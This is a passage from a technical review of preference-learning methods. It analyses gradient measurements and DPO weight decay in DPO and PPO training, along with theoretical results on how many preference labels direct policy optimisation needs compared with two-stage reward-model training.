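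$G$ can be near zero even when the training gradient is large. Suppose the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{final}}$ is (1, 0). A training gradient of (0.1, 0) gives $G=0.1$, while one of (0, 10) gives $G=0$ even though it is a hundred times as long. The size of $G$ also depends on the scale of the loss, so only its sign is comparable between DPO and PPO.

A policy can also improve quickly when the value is near zero. For example, a PPO policy might first learn to give short, correct answers and later learn to add explanations. The early updates would raise the reward but could make the longer final answers less likely.

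The negative values for PPO are also puzzling. If the policy had followed these gradients in small steps, a negative $G$ throughout would mean that the final answers became less likely during training. But those answers consist of the tokens to which the finished policy assigns the highest probability, so they probably became more likely, unless training made the policy spread its probability more widely overall. The measurements may therefore miss part of what changed the policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $G$ does not account for how Adam alters each step and that their checkpoints are far apart, with 400 steps between them for PPO and 1,000 for DPO.

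They also left out batches with unusually large gradients. Such batches were a minority in both methods but more common in DPO, where including them notably changed the curve. Their $G$ was typically large and negative, so the finding that DPO's $G$ stays positive depends on excluding them. They were excluded to imitate gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length. (This is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios.) But excluding a batch removes its contribution to $G$ entirely, even though a batch with a clipped gradient would still change the policy.

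### The chosen and rejected terms

Wang and colleagues also calculated $G$ separately for the two terms in the DPO gradient. At first, raising the chosen responses' probability led towards the final answers, and lowering the rejected responses' probability led away from them. $G$ for the rejected term turned positive around step 3,500, and $G$ for the chosen term turned negative after about step 5,500.

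Wang and colleagues suspect that the switch comes from overfitting to the chosen responses. On their account, making those responses even more likely late in training no longer helps on new prompts, while making the rejected ones less likely moves probability to other likely responses through the squeezing effect. The switch disappeared when they built the set of final answers from training prompts, which supports this explanation. A change in the terms' relative strength does not explain the switch, because their gradients stayed within the same order of magnitude and the chosen term's gradient was always larger.

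The balance between the chosen and rejected terms probably depends on the data and the model. *SynPO* (2025), which applies DPO to video captioning, reports that the rejected term had the larger gradient as training progressed. The policy improved quickly at first but later became worse than the supervised model it started from.

When tokens in PPO training were grouped by the sign of their advantage, those with positive advantages steadily pushed the policy towards the final answers, and those with negative advantages offset this push.

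### Weights and usefulness

A large learning signal does not necessarily move the model towards the final policy. Wang and colleagues split DPO pairs into thirds by weight and found that the third with the largest weights did not consistently contribute most to $G$. They take this as evidence that DPO's implicit reward is unreliable and that the weight mainly reduces overfitting, by giving less influence to pairs the policy has already learned.

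We can infer little from this result about the implicit reward, which is a different quantity from the DPO weight. Some of the pairs with the largest weights are mislabelled, so there is little reason to expect training on them to move the model towards the final policy.

In PPO, Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute advantage and split them into thirds. The bottom third had almost no effect on $G$. The middle third had a positive average advantage but a negative $G$, which they interpret as newly discovered behaviour replacing behaviour that had earlier scored well. The top third had a negative average advantage and the most negative $G$, so PPO's largest signals mostly discouraged tokens.

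The team tried removing the components with negative $G$. In DPO, they left out the rejected term for the first 3,000 steps and the chosen term after step 6,000. In PPO, they left out the middle or the top third of tokens. These changes lowered win rates, made training unstable, or did both, so an update can be useful even if it leads away from the final answers.

Smaller adjustments worked better. One variant of DPO gradually moves weight from the chosen term to the rejected term. One variant of PPO reduces the weight of tokens with large or middling advantages, and another periodically weakens the negative advantages by a few percent. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each policy to the supervised model it started from, averaged over five runs:

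| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 76.7% | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| DPO, shifting from chosen to rejected | 79.9% | 87.9% | 69.5% |
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| PPO, some advantages reduced | 57.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| PPO, negative advantages weakened at intervals | 56.9% | 61.2% | 57.0% |

Most of the gains are small, and the team used the best settings it found for each method. The large gain on Qwen3-1.7B may partly come from a lower effective $\beta$, because halfway through the shift the modified loss is the same as DPO with half the $\beta$. The PPO policies in the table were also only slightly better than the supervised models, and a more successful PPO run might have different gradients.

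### How far the DPO weight falls

The DPO weight clearly falls in real runs, but the amount varies enormously. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, calculated the weight on held-out preference pairs as training went through its first 4,500 examples. The average weight fell by these amounts under standard DPO:

| Model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 63.0% |
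| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The gradient weight fell most slowly in the models whose margin between preferred and rejected responses grew least. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average margin grew by 14.5 for Pythia-410M, 4.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.8 for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's nearly constant weight is therefore a sign that training had barely changed its preferences, at least on these pairs. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because margin growth also differed widely between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

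In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the factor $\sigma(-z)$, which is the DPO weight divided by $\beta$, while training on UltraFeedback for one epoch with $\beta=0.01$. The factor fell from 0.5 to 0.343 for Llama3-8B and 0.379 for Qwen3-8B, where it settled. These are drops of 31% and 24%, respectively, and correspond to margins of about 65 and 50. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 65 would have left 0.3% of the initial weight, although training might not have reached such a margin. In separate runs on Anthropic-HH, the factor decayed faster when $\beta$ was larger.

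These falls are modest compared with those implied by the margins in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger $\beta$ and made repeated passes over a small dataset. In a single pass over a large dataset with a small $\beta$, most of the DPO weight can remain at the end of training.

### A smaller weight with a larger gradient

Qu and colleagues also recorded the gradient norm before clipping in one run of standard DPO and one run of their own method, LSC-DPO. LSC-DPO is the same as DPO until step 84, when it begins to adjust $\beta$. The curvature factor in the table is $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$.

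| Method | Curvature factor, steps 1–83 | Curvature factor, later steps | Gradient norm, steps 1–83 | Gradient norm, later steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.250 | 0.237 | 29.9 | 90.3 |
| LSC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.244 | 29.9 | 73.4 |

Under standard DPO, the gradient norm tripled while the weight fell. The curvature factor fell proportionally less than the weight because it is almost flat around its maximum of 0.25. A value of 0.237 corresponds to $\sigma(-z)\approx0.39$, so the weight was about 23% below its starting value of 0.5. The rest of the gradient must therefore have grown almost fourfold.

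The rest of the gradient is the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. It can grow because unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and DPO often makes rejected tokens very unlikely. It can also grow if the contributions of different pairs start pointing in similar directions. Qu and colleagues didn't measure which of these happened. The early average also includes the warm-up phase, when the learning rate was still rising and the policy had hardly moved, so the table doesn't show how steadily the norm grew afterwards.

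The weight and the gradient norm do not always move in opposite directions. Kruzhilov tested the rescaled DPO loss with $\beta=0$, which gives every pair a weight of one half throughout training. This run and one with $\beta=0.002$ had the highest gradient norms and reached the lowest loss on held-out pairs. A run with $\beta=0.015$, whose weights could shrink more as margins grew, learned more slowly.

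The weight can also vary between pairs independently of the gradient it multiplies. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates the variance of DPO's batch gradient into a part from differences in the weights and a part from differences in the log-probability gradients. Tracking only the weights therefore misses some of the variation in the updates.

Gradient clipping makes the overall size of the weight matter even less. Wang and colleagues limited the gradient norm to 1 in both their DPO and PPO runs, so gradients of length 30 and 90 would both be scaled down to length 1 before they reach Adam. A uniform fall in the DPO weight then has no effect on the step, as long as the gradient stays above the limit. Clipping can therefore do for DPO roughly what advantage normalisation does for PPO, although it fixes the length of the whole gradient rather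 than the spread of the learning signals.

### Attempts to hold the weight up

#### Adjusting beta during training

LSC-DPO tries to keep $\sigma(-z)$ near a target level by changing $\beta$ after every batch:

$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\,\exp\!\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k-z^*)\big].$$

Here $m_k$ is the average margin in batch $k$, $z^*$ is the target for the scaled margin, and $\eta$ now sets how fast $\beta$ changes. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, the average margin is 65, the target is 0.4 and $\eta=0.1$. The scaled margin is 0.65, which is above the target, so the rule multiplies $\beta$ by $e^{-0.025}\approx0.975$. If the margin stayed at 65, $\beta$ would settle at $0.4/65\approx0.0062$ and $\sigma(-z)$ would settle at about 0.40.

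The rule is stable near its target only if $\eta z^*$ is between 0 and 2. This condition was consistent with experiments using a target of 0.4, in which the signal fluctuated widely at $\eta=5$, the edge of the stable range, and failed to follow the target reliably at $\eta=8$.

On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. (Length control corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.) Individual scores have standard errors of about 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the gain on Llama3-8B is roughly twice the uncertainty in the difference. The gain on Qwen3-8B depends heavily on the target:

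| Target for $\sigma(-z)$ | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.450 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.426 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.413 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.401 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.378 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.332 | 19.5% | 13.7% |

Qu and colleagues used a separate dataset to find a promising range of targets, but their headline results use the best target for each model. If both models had used a target of 0.401, the gain on Qwen3-8B would have been only 1.7 points.

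When the signal was held at the highest target, Llama3-8B did worse than the supervised model it started from, which scored 6.8%. This may be because a high target forces $\beta$ down as the margin grows, and a very small $\beta$ does little to keep the policy close to the reference model.

Contrary to what its name suggests, the controller can also reduce the DPO weight. It raises $\sigma(-z)$, but the weight also includes $\beta$, which is falling. At a margin of 65, the weight is 0.0034 with $\beta$ fixed at 0.01, but only 0.0025 with $\beta$ at 0.0062. This may partly explain why the gradient norm was lower under LSC-DPO than under standard DPO.

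With Adam and gradient clipping, the more important effect of lowering $\beta$ is probably on the relative weight of pairs. With $\beta=0.01$, a pair with a margin of 130 gets 43% as much weight as a pair with a margin of 0, and with the lower $\beta$ it gets 62%. LSC-DPO therefore gives a larger share of each update to pairs the policy has already separated. The gains are evidence that adjusting $\beta$ can help, but they don't show that DPO learns too little because its total signal weakens.

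Fixed schedules with the same starting and final $\beta$ as LSC-DPO scored between 19.1% and 20.3% on Llama3-8B. This suggests that reacting to the measured margin is useful, though LSC-DPO scored only about two standard errors of a single score above the best fixed schedule.

The initial value of $\beta$ mattered more than the controller. Standard DPO scored 19.2% with $\beta=0.01$, 8.7% with $\beta=0.1$ and 6.6% with $\beta=0.8$. LSC-DPO fell less, from 22.7% to 19.1% and 15.2%. Qu and colleagues suspected that runs with a large initial $\beta$ had lost too much signal early, so they raised the later target to compensate. This improved all four affected runs, by 1.9 to 5.1 points. But a higher signal target again means a lower $\beta$, so either change could explain the improvement.

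Results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, are a reason for caution about all the AlpacaEval results. Qu and colleagues used it to retest published Llama3-8B policies from an earlier study, with GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original judge. Every policy trained on preferences scored below the supervised model. Standard DPO scored 16.3%, compared with 26.4% for the supervised model. They didn't include LSC-DPO in this test.

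#### Weakening the rejected term

Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate falls when the rejected response is already very unlikely. This weakens the push against that response and slows the growth of the margin inside the sigmoid, so the gradient weight falls more slowly. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, the weight fell by about 25% with the gate, compared with 43.5% without it.

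A gate based on the response's average token probability and one based on its least likely tokens both slowed the fall in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the fall grew from 5.0% to 6.5% with the first gate and to 14.3% with the second. This can happen when a rejected response becomes more likely than under the reference model. Its log-ratio is then positive, so shrinking the log-ratio widens the margin and lowers the weight.

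The gates had a much clearer effect on which responses gained or lost probability. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 on average and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gates, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.2 to 1.3, and that of unrelated responses fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. The margin still grew by at least 8.5, compared with 14.5 under standard DPO.

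It is harder to tell whether the gated policies gave better answers. Two language-model judges preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. But every comparison used the same small set of 30 prompts, so the results are far from independent. Any improvement could also come from the weaker push against rejected responses rather than from the longer-lasting weight.

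### What PPO runs record

Published measurements of PPO's signal are less complete. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that clipping affected less than 5% of the PPO loss per batch on average, across all combinations of datasets and base models. Removing clipping from both the policy and the value network made no meaningful difference. Removing the probability ratio as well, with $\lambda=1$ in the advantage estimate, slightly improved results, if anything. These findings fit the view that the policy changed slowly between batches, so clipping had little effect. They are more relevant to PPO-based RLHF than the collapses that Zhang and colleagues observed in GRPO without clipping.

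*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives training curves for a PPO run that stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The run normalised and clipped the rewards, added a KL penalty, clipped the gradient norm and the value network's loss, and mixed in ordinary language-model training. Because the run used all these safeguards at once, the curves cannot show which of them kept the updates stable.

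Studies of GRPO and related methods, mostly on reasoning tasks, record clipping in more detail. *DCPO* (2025) found that clipping removed the gradient from few tokens overall, but that the share rose late in training on most tasks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after roughly 60 steps, and 97% after 100. An upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio cannot affect these tokens, because a probability above 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. Their gradients are also small, so the few uncertain tokens can supply most of the update.

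The clip fraction is a poor guide to how much a policy learns. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. It clipped about a hundred times the fraction of tokens that GRPO did, yet trained more efficiently. The paper attributes this to noise in GRPO's token-level gradients, so the tokens that remained after clipping may have given a better estimate of the right direction.

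A limited search found no PPO-based RLHF study that reports clip fraction, advantage spread and gradient norm together, and none that logs PPO's and DPO's signals on the same scale. Wang and colleagues come closest by plotting gradient norms for both methods, but they compare only how often extreme values occur.

Raw gradient norms would be hard to compare because DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, while PPO usually averages its loss over tokens. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by 0.05. In a PPO batch with a single 200-token response, the multiplier for a token with an advantage of 1 is only 0.005 after averaging. The norms would therefore differ even if both methods changed the policy equally fast. A fairer measure would be the KL divergence between the policies before and after each optimiser step,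 on the same prompts, because it includes the effects of the learning rate, gradient clipping and Adam.

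## What theory says about the number of preference labels needed

Gradient measurements show how a policy changes during training, but not how many human labels it needs to perform well. Some theorists study that question by analysing what policy each method would reach with unlimited labels, and others by analysing how fast the error falls as the number of labels grows.

### Where unlimited labels lead

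Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with infinitely many preference pairs and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by the objective that both methods share, computed with the true reward. Their two-stage method fits a reward model and then finds the best available policy for it. PPO is one way to carry out the second step, and the theory assumes that this step succeeds. The outcome depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent the ideal policy $\pi^*$:

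| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy can represent $\pi^*$ | Tie, both reach $\pi^*$ | DPO reaches $\pi^*$, the two-stage method can fall short |
| Policy cannot | The two-stage method finds the best available policy, DPO can fall short | Either can win |

A toy problem from the paper's proofs covers both one-sided cases. It has three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model picks each a third of the time. The policy is constrained so that its score for the third response always equals the average of its scores for the first two. It can therefore avoid the bad response only by strongly favouring one of the good ones.

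With $\beta=0.1$, the two-stage method does that. Its reward is almost 1 and its KL penalty is 0.11, for a total of 0.89. DPO stays at the reference model, which has a total of 0.67. Pairs in which the first response beats the third raise the first score relative to the second, and pairs in which the second beats the third lower it by the same amount. These effects cancel however large the reward gap is. A policy without the limitation would split its probability between the two good responses, for a total of 0.96.

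If the reward model has this limitation instead of the policy, the results reverse. The reward model learns the same score for all three responses, so the two-stage method leaves the policy at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

When both models are inadequate, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward differences as DPO's implicit reward. If one model is more flexible than the other, either method can perform better. Shi and colleagues explain all the cases by the fact that each method returns the best policy for its own estimate of the reward, so the method with the better estimate produces the better policy.

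The analysis also covers online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to newly generated and labelled pairs. When both models are inadequate in the same way, online DPO can beat both other methods because it fits the reward on responses generated by the current policy. In the theory, however, the new pairs have true preference labels, so online DPO also uses more human feedback. When only the policy is inadequate, online DPO never beats the two-stage method. In at least one example it does no better than offline DPO, even though it chooses pairs so that its gradient closely approximates that of the shared objective.

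It is hard to tell which cell of the table a real run belongs to, because nobody can check directly whether a language model can represent $\pi^*$. Model size is at best a hint. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which might suggest a weak reward model, but the reward model also had the easier task.

### A disputed condition on the reference model

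Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the tie in the first cell needs a further condition. According to their theorem, the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every preference pair satisfies

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\;>\;-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

This is the condition for $\pi^*$ to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For the two forum-post summaries, the left side is −2. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the right side is −10, so the condition holds. With $\beta=1$, the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The KL penalty is then so strong that the bad summary is still about 2.7 times as likely as the good one under $\pi^*$.

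Both methods can produce that outcome. Given enough labels, DPO with $\beta=1$ reaches a margin of 1, which moves the difference in log-probability from −2 to −1, and the two-stage method ends at the same value. The derivation of DPO uses only the difference between two rewards and does not require $\pi^*$ to rank the chosen response first. Shi and colleagues' proof that the two methods tie does not require this either. Yang and colleagues accept that the RLHF optimum also prefers the rejected response in this case, and call it the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. The "only if" half of their theorem therefore seems wrong under the usual assumptions.

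They are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy prefers the chosen response. If the difference for the forum-post pair rises from −2 to −0.5, the loss falls but the bad summary is still more likely. They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because its gradient is small when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, but every pair starts with the same DPO weight, whatever the reference model prefers. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight for the forum-post pair is still 90% of its initial value when the pair reaches even odds, at a margin of 2. The weight would fall much further by that point only if the reference model favoured the rejected response far more strongly.

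The proposed fix changes the loss to require a wider margin. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard when trained with this change, compared with 28.9% when trained with DPO. A wider margin may well help in practice, but this gain is not evidence about whether the two original objectives differ.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

With a limited number of labels, the two methods can differ even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues trace the difference to what each model has to learn. A reward model only needs to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so it also needs to know how promising each unfinished response is. For the ideal policy, the value of a partial response is

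$$v(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each next token by $e^{v/\beta}$, up to normalisation.

Suppose a summary can begin in two ways, and $\beta=1$. After opening A, the reference model writes a good ending with a reward of 2 in 10% of cases, and a bad one with a reward of 0 otherwise. After opening B, every ending has a reward of 0.5. The values are 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B, so the ideal policy barely changes the reference model's balance between them. If the reference model instead finished A well half the time, A's value would be 1.43 and the ideal policy would shift strongly towards A. A reward model would have the same target in both cases because the rewards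 are identical, but DPO's target for the first token changes.

The value of an opening depends on the reward and the reference model. Both methods have the reference model from the start, so in principle working out the value requires no extra labels. The two-stage method works it out by generating responses and scoring them. DPO never generates a continuation, so it has to infer the values of openings from the labelled pairs. The two-stage method may therefore need fewer labels, but it requires more generated responses and compute.

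Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use search to explain how the advantage can arise even though fitting a reward model can only lose information from the labels. As Shi and colleagues summarise the argument, a simple reward narrows down the policies worth considering. If the true reward is simpler than the ideal policy and a simple reward model can learn it from fewer labels, the second stage returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

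Searching only the policies that are optimal for some plausible reward could save labels, because in many learning problems the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are $2^{10}$ plausible rewards, there are at most $2^{10}$ such policies. If the policy could be any of $2^{100}$, searching all of them would take roughly ten times as many labels as searching the smaller set. DPO could match the two-stage method if it searched only the smaller set, but identifying that set requires solving the reinforcement learning problem for each reward.

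Shi and colleagues cite two of Swamy and colleagues' experiments to support their own theory. One suggests that a policy needs to be larger than a reward model to be adequate for its task. In the other, with Pythia-1.4B, online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a policy that could not represent the optimum, but the gain would also be small if ordinary DPO had already come close to the best policy.

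### A provable gap with two tokens

To turn the argument into a theorem, Shi and colleagues study responses of only two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Each token has a vector of $d$ features, comparable to the last hidden layer of a language model, and the reward is linear in these features. They choose the features so that the reward works out as

$$\frac{r(a,b)}{\beta}=w_{\text{sparse}}\cdot\psi(a)+w_{\text{dense}}\cdot\psi(a)+\psi_1(b).$$

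Here $\psi(a)$ is the first token's feature vector and $\psi_1(b)$ is one feature of the second token. Only $k$ of the $d$ entries in $w_{\text{sparse}}$ are non-zero, whereas all $d$ entries in $w_{\text{dense}}$ can be.

The example builds the middle term into the features of the second token, so the reward model only has to learn the $k$ sparse weights. The policy chooses the second token using a softmax over the tokens that could follow the same first token. The middle term is equal for all of them, so it cancels. The policy therefore has to encode the term in its choice of the first token, where the correct weights are $w_{\text{sparse}}+w_{\text{dense}}$, so it has to learn $d$ weights.

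The theorem measures the squared error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the $n$ training pairs. Up to constants, the errors are

$$\text{reward model: at most }\frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\text{DPO: at least }\frac{d}{n}.$$

With $d=1000$ and $k=50$, $k\log d$ is about 345. The error is about $345/n$ for the reward model and $1000/n$ for DPO, so DPO would need about 2.9 times as many labels for the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. For $d=1000$, the ratio would be 3.4 at 4.2% and 1.9 at 7.5%. These ratios ignore the constants, which could easily be as large as the ratios themselves, so they don't predict how many labels real training would need.

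### How far the theorem reaches

The reward model achieves the rate $k\log d/n$ with an estimator that tries every set of $k$ features and keeps the one that fits best. With 50 features out of 1,000, there are about $10^{85}$ sets. The paper also analyses a computationally efficient estimator that penalises the total size of the weights, but its guaranteed error is much larger, at $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

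DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2\log d$, or 6.9 million pairs in the example. The efficient estimator's guarantee is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is less than $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 2,900 pairs. The first threshold is $k\log^2 d$ times the second, so these ranges never overlap. The table gives the errors for $d=1000$ and $k=50$, again without constants. The DPO column is a guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood at every sample size, but it is also a lower bound only in the last row.

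| Preference pairs | Reward model, costly estimator | Reward model, efficient estimator | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |
| 6,900,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0071 | 0.00014 |

Where DPO's lower bound holds, the guaranteed upper limit on the efficient estimator's error is about 49 times DPO's error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained by this practical method beats DPO. The efficient estimator could still beat DPO, because its actual error may be below that limit, and theory on sparse regression gives faster rates under stronger conditions on the features.

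Developers usually train reward models with plain maximum likelihood rather than either of these estimators. In this example, maximum likelihood fits all $d$ weights and has an error of order $d/n$, as DPO does, and the two methods would fit the same reward differences to the training pairs. The two-stage advantage in the theorem comes from an estimator that exploits sparsity, so it carries over to practice only if ordinary training of a large network also tends to produce simple rewards. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

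The comparison also favours the reward model, which receives the dense term inside its features, while the lower bound for DPO treats the same term as unknown. The policy uses those features too, so a DPO estimator could in principle compute $w_{\text{dense}}$ from them and penalise only departures from it. The paper's appendix proves the rate $k\log d/n$ for estimators that search near a known vector in this way. The lower bound is therefore best understood as a limit on DPO when it doesn't use the information about partial responses in the features and the reference model. This limit applies to standard DPO, but not to every method that trains a policy directly.

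A second theorem compares the final policies instead of the reward estimates. With the computationally intensive estimator, the two-stage policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, and DPO falls short by at least $d^2/n$ in the worst case. At 6.9 million pairs in the example, the two-stage method's upper bound is 0.22 and DPO's lower bound is 0.14, so the bounds don't show which policy is better. Adding pairs doesn't help, because DPO's lower bound falls faster than the two-stage upper bound. For $d=1000$, the bounds can separate the policies only if $k$ is about 20 or less. With the efficient estimator, the bounds never separate them.

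The example is also unusual in that it has a single prompt, every response in the data is one token written twice, and both models are given the correct weights for the second token. Shi and colleagues say the theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold. They also point out that the gap disappears in the simpler model common in earlier theory, where each whole response has one feature vector and the policy normalises over whole responses. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, build on this work but also caution that its strongest results depend on stylised constructions.

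### Experiments with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested both parts of their theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public dataset about safe and helpful answers. They took the true reward from an existing model that scores harmlessness.

To test the four cases, the team weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better with a weak policy and an accurate reward model. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was. When neither was weak, the two-stage method gained a clear advantage as the team scaled up the reward. This fits the theory, since the gradient of online DPO approximates the shared objective less well when rewards are large.

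For stability, the second stage in these runs used a squared loss on pairs of fresh responses, $(\Delta r-\beta m)^2$, instead of PPO. Its gradient has the same linear pull towards the optimal margin as the KL-penalised policy gradient, but there is no clipping or advantage normalisation. Online DPO also received its labels from the true reward, so it is not surprising that it beat a method with a deliberately weakened reward model. These runs support the theory's predictions about where each method ends up, but they don't compare the methods with equal numbers of labels.

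The experiment on label efficiency used 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The team trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model, then compared how well the reward model and DPO's implicit reward had learned the preferences. They ran the comparison separately for labels about which answer was better and labels about which was safer. With both, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

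This is the paper's most direct evidence that DPO needs more labels to learn a reward, and it doesn't depend on an artificial two-token task. However, the experiment doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason, because it doesn't vary how sparse the reward is. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of specific tokens, so what DPO learns from one wording might transfer poorly to another, which could produce the same result without any sparsity.

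The training settings could matter too. Both models had the same learning rate, although $\beta$ multiplies the DPO gradient and not the reward model's, and the team did not tune these settings extensively. One reward model, trained on 9,000 safety pairs, also received six passes over the data instead of the usual three. Reward modelling is only the first stage of the two-stage method, so the reward model's advantage could shrink or disappear when a policy trains against it.

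### Rates that seem to favour DPO

An earlier analysis reaches a conclusion that looks like the opposite. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume a reward that is linear in $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, apart from normalisation. They measure how far each policy's true reward falls below that of the best possible policy. Leaving out logarithms, a term for the KL penalty and factors for how well the data cover the features, the shortfalls are

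$$\text{two-stage: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

DPO's shortfall is larger at first but falls faster. With $d_R=d_P=1000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two are equal at 100,000 pairs:

| Preference pairs | Two-stage method | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to perform better when $n$ is much larger than the number of features. They expect the two-stage method to perform better when $n$ is smaller than that number, which they consider the usual situation for large language models.

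Nika and colleagues' result differs from Shi and colleagues' partly because of its assumptions. Nika and colleagues do not assume that the reward is sparse, so their reward model can benefit only from having fewer features. Their main analysis also treats a whole response as one action with one feature vector, so the policy does not have to learn the value of partial responses.

The two papers also score policies differently. Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty, since both methods aim to maximise the penalised objective. Nika and colleagues count only the true reward, so both methods lose some reward by staying close to the reference model. This loss can be as large as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model, and more labels do not reduce it. The comparison in the table leaves out this loss.

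For language models, the omitted term can be much larger than the others. If the best response to a prompt has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 60 from that model. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the loss is then 6, although rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1. The two-stage method can reduce the term by lowering $\beta$ towards zero. DPO can't lower $\beta$ as far, because its other term grows as $\beta$ shrinks. Nika and colleagues calculate that DPO does best with $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Its rate is then $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which has the same dependence on $n$ as the two-stage rate, so DPO loses its apparent advantage at large $n$.

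The crossover at 100,000 pairs is doubtful for a more basic reason. Suppose the reward and policy use the same features, both methods use the same $\beta$, and the reference model belongs to the same class of policies. DPO's implicit reward can then represent the same linear functions as the reward model. Both methods fit that reward to the same labels by maximum likelihood, and RLHF's second stage turns the fitted reward into the policy that DPO has already found. Apart from any limits on the size of the weights, the two policies are identical, so neither can be better at any $n$.

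The two rates differ because the proofs treat small errors differently. Near the maximum of a smooth objective, a small error in the reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The DPO analysis uses this fact, while the two-stage analysis uses a bound proportional to the error itself. Applying the squared bound to the two-stage method with a fixed $\beta$ gives a shortfall of order $d_R/(\beta n)$ on the penalised objective, the same as DPO's when the dimensions match. The rates are therefore weak evidence that DPO overtakes the two-stage method once there are enough labels.

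Nika and colleagues' other results agree better with those of Shi and colleagues. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy can represent the regularised optimum, the guarantee for the two-stage method includes an error term that remains however many labels are collected. DPO's guarantee has a corresponding term, but lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows can shrink it. Shi and colleagues also find that DPO has the advantage in this case.

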